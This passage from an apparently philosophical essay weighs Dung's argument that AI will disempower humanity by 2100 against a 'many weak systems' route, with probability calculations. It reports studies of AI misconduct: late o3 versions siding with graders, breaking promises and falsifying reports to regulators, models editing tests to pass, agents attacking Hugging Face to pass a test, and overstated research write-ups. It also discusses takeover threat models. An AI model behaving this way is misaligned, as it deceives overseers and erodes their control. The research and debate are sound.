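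A defender of Drexler could divide up the coordinator's job too. Each month, a new copy of a planning program could read the project file, propose the next month's work and then stop. No copy would run long enough to pursue a five-year goal, but the file would last, and the copies working towards the purpose written in it would together plan for five years, much as a group can carry out a plan that none of its members holds. This arrangement has a safety advantage, because officials can read the purpose and change it by editing the file. So coordination brings back planning, but not necessarily a purpose that people can't change.

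Drexler's model supports only part of the many-systems reply. It makes it plausible that a collection of limited systems could do nearly all of people's work, but officials are still in charge as long as they choose between the plans. The reply works only if they also stop choosing, and the coordinator then has to be a better planner.

### Long tasks and long-range goals

The word "agentic" can refer to two traits that an AI need not have together. One is the ability to keep a project on course for months or years. The other is having long-range goals of its own, which it would pursue without being asked or after being told to stop.

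Suppose the ministry hires someone to run the hospital project, then cancels it in the third year. A competent manager with no further stake in the project would file the drawings and look for another job. One who had made the hospital her cause would leak documents to the newspapers, hide money in other budgets and keep the builders on site. Both could have run the project equally well until the cancellation.

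Dung's dimensions of agency separate planning from autonomy, which includes the ability to develop new goals that no designer intended. Dung counts cats as highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences over their lives, though they can't plan complex projects. Conversely, a system that planned brilliantly for decades towards whatever its employer had chosen would be strong in planning but have little autonomy.

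The separation is less clear in a real job. A good project manager asks for a bigger budget, wins over the neighbours and argues against cancelling the hospital. These are small attempts to gain influence, and a system that never made them would be a poor replacement. The ministry needs a manager who will be resourceful for three years and then stop when told. Many people do this, partly because they care about the law, their reputations and their lives outside work, and an AI would need something with the same effect.

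So the inference in the second half of the dilemma is too quick, because a system could be able to replace people without being strongly agentic. Whether the systems companies build will be like this depends on how capable they become and what else they acquire in training.

### What agents could do by late 2026

By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such agents could replace much of what a programmer does in a week, if someone else chooses the tasks. The hospital project would take more than a thousand working days, and much of the work would be deciding what to do next.

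Research is a good test of that kind of judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their findings, which would be a serious fault in a manager whose directors read only the summaries. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it. In an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

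Google DeepMind's figures show a similar gap between doing the work and directing it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code in October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The 88% is hard to interpret because an engineer who spends five minutes correcting an agent's approach counts the same as one who writes half the code. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

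For now, the first half of the dilemma describes AI research fairly well. Agents do a large share of the work, and people still have influence because the agents need direction. This could change quickly, since agents could do far less a year earlier. The many-systems reply concerns a future in which agents no longer need direction. Evidence about how training affects their aims is more useful for judging that future than a list of their current abilities.

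### Whether training produces aims that carry over

Developers teach agents to handle longer tasks largely through reinforcement learning. An automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do the job well, or it might learn to work out what will score highly and do that. The two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards good work.

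Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model puts its grader ahead of its users. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and blog posts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party liked, never how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If both copies wrote code in the style they believed the grader preferred, they were putting the grader ahead of the users.

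The swap matters because a helpful model that learns only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, since a capable model might recognise the test and give the answer the testers seemed to want.

They measured how strongly a model sided with the grader by the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)]

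*R*₁ is how often the model does something when it believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and *R*₂ is how often it does the same thing when it believes the reverse. A difference in percentages would understate changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. That makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. The gap grew clearly on short Python problems, but results were mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

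Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the gap calculated from the formula.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
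|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was honest when it believed honesty would score well. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator. So a tendency to please the grader showed up in quotation marks, promises and official reports, which have little in common except that they might be scored.

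The researchers checked their method on models with known loyalties. They trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right loyalty, though the model trained to please users often still leaned towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. In the larger of the two effects, the average shift in the grader's favour on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that.

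These results come from one training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. The released o3 had also gone through safety training, which these versions had not.

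*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the documents may not have had their intended effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method needed a lot of adjustment and that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model seek reward, but nobody yet knows how often it does.

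### How an unrewarded habit can spread

A habit can become more common in training even if no grader rewards it, so long as it tends to accompany high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its usual form, the equation is:

change in average *s* = Cov(*w*, *s*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*s*)/*w̄*

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows some trait, *w* is the answer's score, *w̄* is the average score, and E means an average. The first term is selection, in which answers that score well become more common, along with their traits. The second covers changes in the trait as it passes from one round to the next.

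Suppose half of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants. Those answers score 0.6 on average and the others 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average score is 0.5, so if the second term is zero, the share of guessing answers rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%, in one round. After another round it is about 69%. Guessing spread because it was correlated with higher scores, although nobody rewarded guessing itself.

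*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracked patterns of activity inside a small model during 20 rounds of training on school mathematics problems. The researchers kept the part of the network that produced these patterns fixed, which removed the equation's second term. The equation then predicted the patterns' rise and fall accurately. Some patterns levelled off early while the model's answers kept improving, so a trait that spreads at first may later stop. The researchers didn't identify what the patterns meant, so the experiment supports the equation but doesn't show that anything like a goal spread this way.

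In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), van der Weij and co-authors set out a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common, and tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

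Suppose, for example, that a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. A trick that works for only one kind of task gets 1,000 attempts of practice if they are spread evenly over 10 kinds, but only 10 if they are spread over 1,000. Guessing what the grader will reward is useful for every kind, so it gets all 10,000 attempts either way. Careful reading and arithmetic are also useful everywhere, so variety should favour them too, which a developer would want.

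A system that can replace a manager has to cope with unfamiliar problems, so developers have good reason to vary its training. That training might also give it an aim nobody assigned. The aim could be hard to remove, because a model can pursue its own aim and still score as high as an obedient one if it correctly guesses what the grader wants. Training would then have nothing to correct.

### How far a reward-seeker's aims reach

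An AI can keep the same aim from task to task without caring about the distant future. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a reward-seeker that cares only about the reward for what it is doing now. Separate copies of it generally share no goal, and it would take little to satisfy many of them. Such a system would cheat on today's test but have no reason to spend ten years gaining control of the electricity supply. Redwood Research expects these systems to be easier to defend against than schemers with long-range plans, though it thinks vastly superhuman ones would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

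Højmark and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a model might try to score well with its grader in order to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes that would remove that aim. Such a model would have a long-range goal, and reward would be a means to it. Their method can't distinguish this model from one whose only goal is reward, since both change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change.

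Evidence from other kinds of experiment doesn't settle the matter either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, including agency, strategic deception and self-preservation. Three reviewers rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for six of the eight properties, including agency, "weakly plausible", meaning that it was supportive but had serious weaknesses. They found the evidence on self-replication contradictory, and the evidence on whether AI knows its own situation slightly negative. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold in real use.

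The review is a limited guide to 2026 because it covers systems available only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that it over-represents well-known studies with striking results. They describe agency in terms of autonomy, impact on the world, complexity of goals, and generality. A system could score high on all four while working only on goals that people had chosen for it. Better evidence of agency in this sense would therefore not show that a system has long-range goals of its own, and treating it as if it did would repeat the equivocation. They also leave out loss of control through delegation, so their findings can't show whether the many-systems route is more or less likely than a bid for power.

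### What happens to the equivocation objection

The equivocation objection depends on a gap between the agents that companies will build and the agents that would seek power. If the gap is closing, the objection is weaker, because companies would be building the strong agents that the original argument requires. Defenders of the original argument would then have less need for the many-systems reply. Considering each part of strong agency separately shows where the gap has closed.

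| | Needed to replace a manager? | Needed for a planned bid for power? | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and adapting over long projects | Yes | Yes | Day-long software tasks; poor results on open-ended research |
| Using means outside the assignment | Some, within limits | Yes | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test |
| An aim nobody assigned | No | Usually | Late versions of o3 sided with the grader; no such effect in Olmo 3 |
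| An aim that reaches years ahead | No, because the employer can supply it | Yes | Little so far |

The first two rows have changed most. Grace's weak pseudo-agents, such as the house-tidying machine with its list of rules, no longer resemble the most capable products companies sell. Anyone who relied on the objection because they thought useful AI wouldn't plan or look for unexpected means should now give it much less weight. The third row has changed somewhat. The objection still stands on the fourth row, because there is little evidence that AI systems will have far-reaching aims of their own, although commercial pressure gives a reason to expect them to plan well.

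The many-systems reply works better against this narrower objection than against the original. The dilemma leaves out systems that plan for years towards goals their employers set, and these could replace managers, officials and researchers, which a house-tidying machine never could. The dilemma would apply again if training for long tasks regularly produced long-range aims too, because most systems able to replace people would then be strong agents. Tests with short coding tasks can't show whether this happens. A more direct test would be to give agents a project lasting several months, cancel it halfway, and record what they do next.

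## Whether the reply reaches the same conclusion

Suppose that in 2100 software runs the banks, courts and power stations. It plans years ahead towards goals that people once set, and none of it seeks power. People live comfortably, but they couldn't take back control if they tried. Dung predicted that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Whether this future would prove him right depends on what he meant by disempowerment, and his paper supports both a broad and a narrow reading.

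### Two readings of the conclusion

Neither Dung's conclusion nor his general definition mentions an agent. He defines disempowerment as "any condition where, permanently, humanity is unable to determine its own future", whatever the cause. On this broad reading, the comfortable future counts as disempowerment.

He describes the forms of disempowerment short of extinction more narrowly. He compares people to chimpanzees and writes that AI systems would have formed goals "independently of human wishes" and would decide how people live. A footnote adds that the systems must "actually exert their power over humans", rather than merely be able to.

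The software in the example meets part of this account. It exerts power in an ordinary sense by refusing loans and cutting off electricity, but it is debatable whether its goals are independent of human wishes. The bank's directors chose the lending program's target. If they died fifty years ago and nobody alive can change it, the target no longer depends on what any living person wants. But the program still didn't form the goal itself, whereas humans formed their goals independently of chimpanzees.

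In an April 2024 forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett called the definition of disempowerment vague. He wrote that it failed to separate much worse futures from one in which people receive less than 1% of the world's income but live well. Dung conceded that he could have been clearer, and said that his account mainly fitted "perpetual oppression or extinction". Oppression suggests an oppressor, which the many-systems route doesn't need. Dung thought the ambiguity affected his argument only at premise 4, but it matters much more for the many-systems reply, because it determines whether that reply reaches his conclusion.

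The broad reading has a difficulty too, because humanity may never have determined its future. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, mention the argument that people can't lose control they never had. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Humanity has had some control in this sense. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and largely did so.

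Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. This supports the broad reading, on which the question is what people can still do. But they treat control as a matter of degree and think the potential to lose some of it has long existed. Dung's conclusion is much stronger, since it concerns a permanent loss that covers humanity's whole future.

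### The premises one by one

Even if the many-systems route makes Dung's conclusion true on the broad reading, it does so with few of his premises.

| Dung's premise | What it assumes | Many weakly agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Humanity can build AI capable of disempowering it | The AI would succeed if it tried | No clear answer, because the systems don't try |
| 2. If humanity can, someone will | Strong incentives to build such AI | The incentives apply, though the word "capable" doesn't |
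| 3. Some of this AI will be misaligned | Some systems won't try to do what their designers want | Unnecessary: every program may do what its designers want |
| 4. Some misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity | A system that seeks this result | False of them |
| 5. It will succeed | It is capable and it tries | Doesn't apply, because nothing tries |

The incentives behind premise 2 support the many-systems reply better than they support Dung's argument. Dung accepts that perhaps nobody will set out to build AI that could disempower humanity, so he also has to claim that AI built for profit or war will turn out to have that power. The reply requires only that companies build and buy software that does people's work, which they are already trying to do.

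Dung also discusses delegation, noting in support of premise 1 that people might voluntarily give AI control of important infrastructure. He thinks this would help a hostile system, which could spread copies of itself over the internet and become impossible to switch off. In the many-systems reply, by contrast, dependence on the infrastructure disempowers people even if no system resists.

The two arguments also differ in how many groups have to make a mistake. Suppose 190 countries hand their important decisions to AI and five refuse. Dung's argument is unaffected, because one misaligned AI anywhere could be enough. Having many independent groups at work even strengthens it, since any of them might slip. The many-systems route might fail, because people in the five countries could still teach everyone else how to judge a loan or run a power grid. The reply therefore needs a reason why no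 group would hold out.

The two arguments also differ in their support for premise 5. It is nearly true by Dung's definition of "capable", but the many-systems reply can't use that definition, so it needs evidence that people would permanently lose control.

### A replacement argument

Written out in the same style, the reply becomes a new argument:

1. AI systems that are not strongly agentic will become able to do nearly all the work for which firms and governments now need people, including making decisions.
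2. If they become able to do this work, firms and governments nearly everywhere will hand it to them.
3. If firms and governments do so, people will lose the practical ability to take the decisions back.
4. If people lose that ability, they will never regain it.
5. If people never regain it, humanity will be permanently unable to determine its own future.

It follows that humanity will be permanently unable to determine its own future, which is Dung's broad definition almost word for word. Like his argument, this one is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise.

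The evidence about AI agents, competition and lost skill partly supports premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 is the weakest, because people can relearn what they have forgotten and the argument doesn't assume that anything would try to stop them. Premise 5 is open to dispute, though it looks true by definition. If software faithfully carried out plans that people had chosen, one could say that people had determined their future even though they could no longer change it.

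### Why a new argument doesn't rescue the old one

An engineer predicts that a bridge will fall because one of its welds has cracked. A colleague examines the weld and finds it sound. The engineer then discovers that the river is washing away the ground under one of the piers. The bridge may well fall, and it would be foolish to keep driving over it. But the colleague was right about the weld, and replacing it would not stop the erosion under the pier.

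The equivocation objection likewise concerns the support for premise 4. Evidence that banks are handing their lending to software gives no reason to think that any AI will try to disempower humanity, so the objection stands. But it becomes less reassuring, because people could lose control even if the objection is correct.

Dung sketches an alternative route in which a person or group uses AI to seize control of everyone else, but he sets it aside as a different argument. The many-systems route should be treated the same way, since it has even less in common with his premises.

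*The Veto Variable* (2026) plays down the difference between routes to disempowerment. It argues that a single AI with no competitors, correctly aimed at human welfare, could still find it rational to leave people with formal authority that has no force. Kulveit and co-authors reach a similar end state through competition among many systems. *The Veto Variable* concludes that we should be concerned about the end state rather than any particular route to it. This is a good reason to describe the end state carefully, but it doesn't show that either route is likely, and anyone trying to prevent the end state still has to know which route to guard against.

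### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales finds another equivocation in arguments about AI and power, between "power-to", the capacity to do things, and "power-over", the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Instrumental convergence is about power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it, as when a researcher gets rich by curing cancer. So even a successful power-seeking AI wouldn't automatically disempower people, though Bales describes three ways it might.

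Domination means having illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach is trying to help them. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and a sense of purpose. Disenfranchisement means that humans lose influence over how civilisation develops. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense under a human dictator, since a human would still be shaping civilisation.

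The table compares the strong-agent route, in which at least one misaligned and strongly agentic AI takes control, with the many-systems route.

| | Strong-agent route | Many-systems route |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Plausible if the AI needs people's labour or fears them, and force works better than trade | Little support, because no AI need control anyone |
| Incapacitation | Plausible if the AI's goals require most of the world's resources | Possible if many small demands add up |
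| Disenfranchisement | Plausible if the AI's goals are large and reach far into the future | Best supported, because people stop making the decisions that matter |

Domination is harder to establish than it looks, even for a strong agent. A weak AI couldn't control people, while a vastly superior one would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between a "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure it exists. Even there, an AI might do better by trading with people than by fighting them, as countries often do. The many-systems route offers even less support for domination. A bank's owners might dominate borrowers through a lending program, but people would still hold the power.

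On incapacitation, Bales mentions that many systems could together take what people need even if each took only a little, as locusts strip a field. If a hundred data centres each took 1% of a river, the farms downstream would get no water, though none of the data centres was meant to empty it. But he assumes that the systems are outside human control. While people still control the data centres, the farmers can go to court or ask for a law. Bales doesn't pursue this further because he thinks the combined behaviour of many systems would need its own paper.

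Disenfranchisement fits the many-systems route best. Bales allows that many systems with modest goals could disenfranchise people without aiming to. He also notes that using AI in more and more settings might make the world too complex for people to understand or shape, and he counts this as a form of disempowerment separate from takeover.

But disenfranchisement can be mild. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People have no say in most of what happens, yet their lives may be excellent. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment. Thorstad adds that many of the outcomes Bales describes could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The many-systems route therefore best supports the kind of disempowerment that is least certain to be terrible.

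### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, classifies risks by how the damage happens. In a decisive risk, an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI, leads to extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative risk is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networks through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

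Kasirzadeh's scenario, like the many-systems route, has many causes and no central AI, but it ends with society breaking down. In the many-systems route, society can keep working smoothly after it has stopped needing people. Kasirzadeh's distinction is also more about pace and causes than agency. A strong agent could gather influence quietly for thirty years, and many simple trading programs could crash a market in minutes.

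Kasirzadeh considers the objection that a collapse of civilisation isn't what people usually fear from AI, and that earlier collapses neither killed everyone nor proved unrecoverable. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how a COVID-19 outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and most economies did recover from COVID-19. A collapse might even return some decisions to people by breaking the software that had been making them.

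### Extinction, permanence and the date

Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment. An AI with a misaligned goal could use the land and materials that people live on, and killing everyone would be a simple way to stop them interfering. If the AI didn't need human labour, it would have little reason to keep people alive. These reasons apply to an agent that weighs people's lives against its own goal, but not to programs that approve loans and schedule trains.

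thezvi nevertheless thinks people are unlikely to survive for long after they have voluntarily handed AIs control of the future and a growing share of its resources. That is plausible if the AIs spend the resources on purposes of their own. If they only do assigned tasks, and feeding people is one of the tasks, someone has to explain why people would starve. Kulveit and co-authors offer an explanation in which automated firms outbid people for land. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that extinction always needs a separate explanation of this kind, because people live in many places, rely on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt.

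Bales gives a more modest reason for concern. People who want humanity to continue now make many of the decisions on which its survival depends, and handing those decisions to systems without that aim removes a safeguard. This applies to weakly agentic systems too, so the many-systems route could make extinction more likely without making it probable.

Permanence is also harder to explain without a strong agent. A strong agent would stop people from regaining control, as guards stop a prisoner from leaving an island. People who lost control to weak systems would be more like castaways, who stay because there is no boat, and nobody would try to stop a ship that came for them. Their loss would be permanent only if no reform succeeded, no breakdown forced people to relearn old skills, and no country kept those skills alive. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, failing to recover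 by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

A strong agent doesn't guarantee permanent disempowerment either. Bales suggests that an AI might dominate people only while they were useful or dangerous to it, and leave them alone once it had outgrown them. Dung avoids this problem by definition, since he doesn't count an AI as capable if it could disempower people only temporarily.

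Dung chose 2100 as a compromise between a later date, which would make his argument more plausible, and an earlier one, which would make its conclusion more striking. He says that a loss of control soon after 2100 would contradict the letter of his argument but not its spirit. The many-systems route could take much longer. If firms and governments finished handing over their work in 2070, a 25-year-old who had learned to do it by hand could teach others until retiring at 65, in 2110, and people might keep the ability to recover for generations after that. A defender can give up the date without losing much, but giving up permanence would be far more serious, because the outcome would no longer be disempowerment even on the broad reading.

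### Giving up control by choice

People might also hand over control on purpose, and AI leaders were already arguing about this by November 2026. That month, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should often cede authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding that view, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

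Whether a chosen handover counts as disempowerment depends on whether people can undo it. A country that lets an AI set its budget this year and can stop next year has only delegated the task, but one that dissolves its parliament and destroys every means of reviving it has lost control. This is true even if all its citizens voted for it, just as someone who gives away a fortune is no longer rich. The vote would also bind people who weren't yet born. On Dung's broad definition, an irreversible handover by all of humanity would be disempowerment, because the definition doesn't mention how humanity lost control.

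Supporters of such a handover could answer that the voters did determine the future, by deciding who would run it. Bales grants something close to this, that humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation if people left a plan and AI systems carried it out after humans were gone. That is convincing if the plan is detailed and the systems follow it faithfully, but much less so if the plan is only to let the AI do whatever it thinks best.

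Consent also affects which of Bales's terms apply. If everyone freely agreed to be governed by an AI, it might not dominate them, just as the coach does not dominate the team, but they would still be disenfranchised.

The many-systems route seldom involves a choice of this kind. A bank can choose a lending program and a court can choose a sentencing program without anyone choosing a world in which people decide nothing important. Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The many-systems reply challenges that distinction, because people who hand over enough separate tasks might have little power left to govern.

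### Whether the outcome would be bad

Commenting on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power relative to AI could be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost much of their influence in the industrial revolution, but it didn't necessarily make them worse off, and it made most other people better off. The interests of AI systems might also count. People could live on their property and investments, as pensioners do, and trade with AI systems under laws that protected both.

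Others in the discussion doubted that such laws would hold. Chimpanzees could never have protected their forests by passing a law against humans. One person also asked whether AI systems would end up owning everything if they invested better than people did.

These replies, like Barnett's argument, are about AI systems with goals of their own. Barnett's argument has a different weakness when applied to the many-systems route. Aristocrats lost power to other people, who used it to improve their own lives. If power passes to programs that only carry out assigned tasks, those programs may not be able to benefit from it. Anyone defending such a future would have to argue that people gain enough health and wealth to make up for having no say.

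Carlsmith's version of the disempowerment argument has one premise that the problem will grow until it disempowers all of humanity, and a separate premise that this would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that a critic can reject the second premise, for example by arguing that humanity's successors might be wiser than humans.

Dung argues more directly that the outcome would be bad because roughly 8 billion people would die or suffer some other very significant harm. That follows if AI kills or oppresses people, but not obviously if they live well on 1% of the world's income. A defender who relies on the many-systems route therefore needs another reason to call the outcome bad. One possible reason is that people could do nothing to restore their comfort if the systems stopped providing it.

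### The charge of changing the claim

A critic might accuse defenders of swapping a hard claim for an easier one. When asked why an AI would try to seize power, a defender answers that no AI has to, because people could lose their influence to ordinary software. Once the critic accepts that this is possible, the defender goes back to warning that AI will probably kill everyone by 2100.

The charge is partly right. Any future that fits Dung's narrow account also fits his broad definition, but the comfortable future fits only the broad one. The broad conclusion is therefore a weaker claim, and at least as probable as the narrow one.

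Defenders can reply that they didn't invent the weaker claim to escape an objection, since Dung states the broad definition first and offers the comparison with chimpanzees as an illustration. The replacement argument isn't easy to establish either. Dung's argument requires one sufficiently powerful AI to try to disempower humanity, while the replacement argument requires nearly every firm and government to hand over its work, and people never to recover even though nothing is suppressing them.

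This is a good answer if the defender claims only the broad conclusion, but it fails if the defender cites loan officers' forgotten skills as a reason to expect extinction. Dung's predictions that people will die and that it will happen by 2100 depend on his original premises. Anyone who replaces those premises has to argue for the predictions again or give them up.

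## How much the extra routes add to the risk, and what would prevent each

Dung treats the probability he gets from his argument as a lower bound on the chance of disempowerment, because humanity could also lose control in ways the argument leaves out. On his broad definition, the many-systems route is one of those ways. It can make disempowerment more likely overall, even though it doesn't support premise 4. How much it adds depends on how often weak systems would disempower people in futures where no strong agent did.

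### Adding two routes

To find the chance that at least one of two things happens, one adds their separate chances and subtracts the chance of both:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose, for illustration, that disempowerment has a 10% chance of happening by the strong-agent route and an 8% chance of happening by the many-systems route. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the strong-agent route then happens in 100 and the many-systems route in 80. If the routes are independent, both happen in 8% of the 100 strong-agent futures, which is 8 futures. Adding 100 and 80 counts those 8 twice, so the correct total is 100 + 80 − 8 = 172 futures, or 17.2%.

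| How the routes are related | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 17.2% |
| B happens only when A does | 8% | 10% |
| A and B never happen together | 0% | 18% |

The second row is for readers who think weak systems are dangerous only because they leave people helpless against a strong one. In that row, the many-systems route adds no risk. The third row is for readers who count only the route by which humanity actually loses control, since people can permanently lose control only once.

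Suppose the equivocation objection persuades someone to lower A from 10% to 4%. If the routes are independent, the total falls from 17.2% to 4% + 8% − 0.32%, or about 11.7%. The fair comparison is with 17.2%, not with the 10% originally assigned to the strong-agent route alone, because the 8% for the many-systems route was there before the objection too. That second route keeps disempowerment a serious possibility, but it doesn't offset the drop of about 5.5 percentage points.

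### Shared causes

The routes are probably not independent, because both need companies to build powerful AI and people to use it widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a probability tree in which two paths to doom share their first steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability *p*₁ and takes over with probability *p*₂. With probability *p*₃, its goals then conflict with human flourishing, which leads to extinction. If they don't conflict, doom still follows with probability *p*₄. The total probability of doom is *p*₁*p*₂[*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃)*p*₄], so halving *p*₁ halves the risk on both paths. But the tree assigns zero risk from AI if there is no takeover, so it leaves out the many-systems route.

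The missing branch, in which many weak systems disempower people, is easy to add. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI comes into wide use. In 20% of those futures a strong agent disempowers people, and in 16% of the rest many weak systems do. The strong-agent route then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, and the weak-systems route adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.16 = 6.4%, for a total of 16.4%. The total is slightly less than 17.2% because a strong agent may already have taken over in the futures where weak systems could have done the damage.

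The overlap grows if both routes depend on something less likely. If powerful AI has only a 20% chance of being widely used, but wide use would give the strong-agent route a 50% chance and the many-systems route a 40% chance, the strong-agent route still comes to 10%. The many-systems route adds only 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%.

Delegation might also make a takeover easier. An AI taking over the electricity supply has less to seize if people have already given it the controls, and people who have forgotten how to run the grid can't safely switch the AI off. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 14% if people delegate heavily and 6% if they don't, and both cases are equally likely. The overall chance is then 10%, and limiting delegation everywhere would lower it to 6%. Even someone who worries only about takeovers would therefore have a reason to limit the delegation of jobs such as approving loans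 and running the grid.

### Ten arguments are not ten routes

AI Impacts lists ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and it separates loss of control and multi-agent dynamics from the argument about competent, misaligned agents. The total risk depends on how much the arguments overlap, so a separate argument doesn't necessarily add its own share. If each described an independent route with a 5% chance, the total would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but if all ten described the same route, it would be 5%.

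According to a footnote to the list, the arguments often don't involve independent scenarios or evidence. One argument, for example, is that AI will dominate people through superior abilities, as people dominate other species. This largely restates the argument that competent agents with the wrong goals will win. The argument from expert opinion doesn't describe a scenario. Arguments like these can change someone's estimate of the risk from a route, but they don't add new routes.

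The headings on loss of control and multi-agent dynamics are more distinct, because both could apply even if no AI were misaligned. But the many-systems route needs both delegation and competition, so counting the two headings as separate routes would overstate the risk.

### What experts expect

Surveys seldom ask about the two routes separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave each participant one of three similar questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. The question about control covers both routes, since people could be unable to control AI that resists them or AI they have come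 to depend on.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks, in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carried on as usual, and once assuming that those bodies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

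The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
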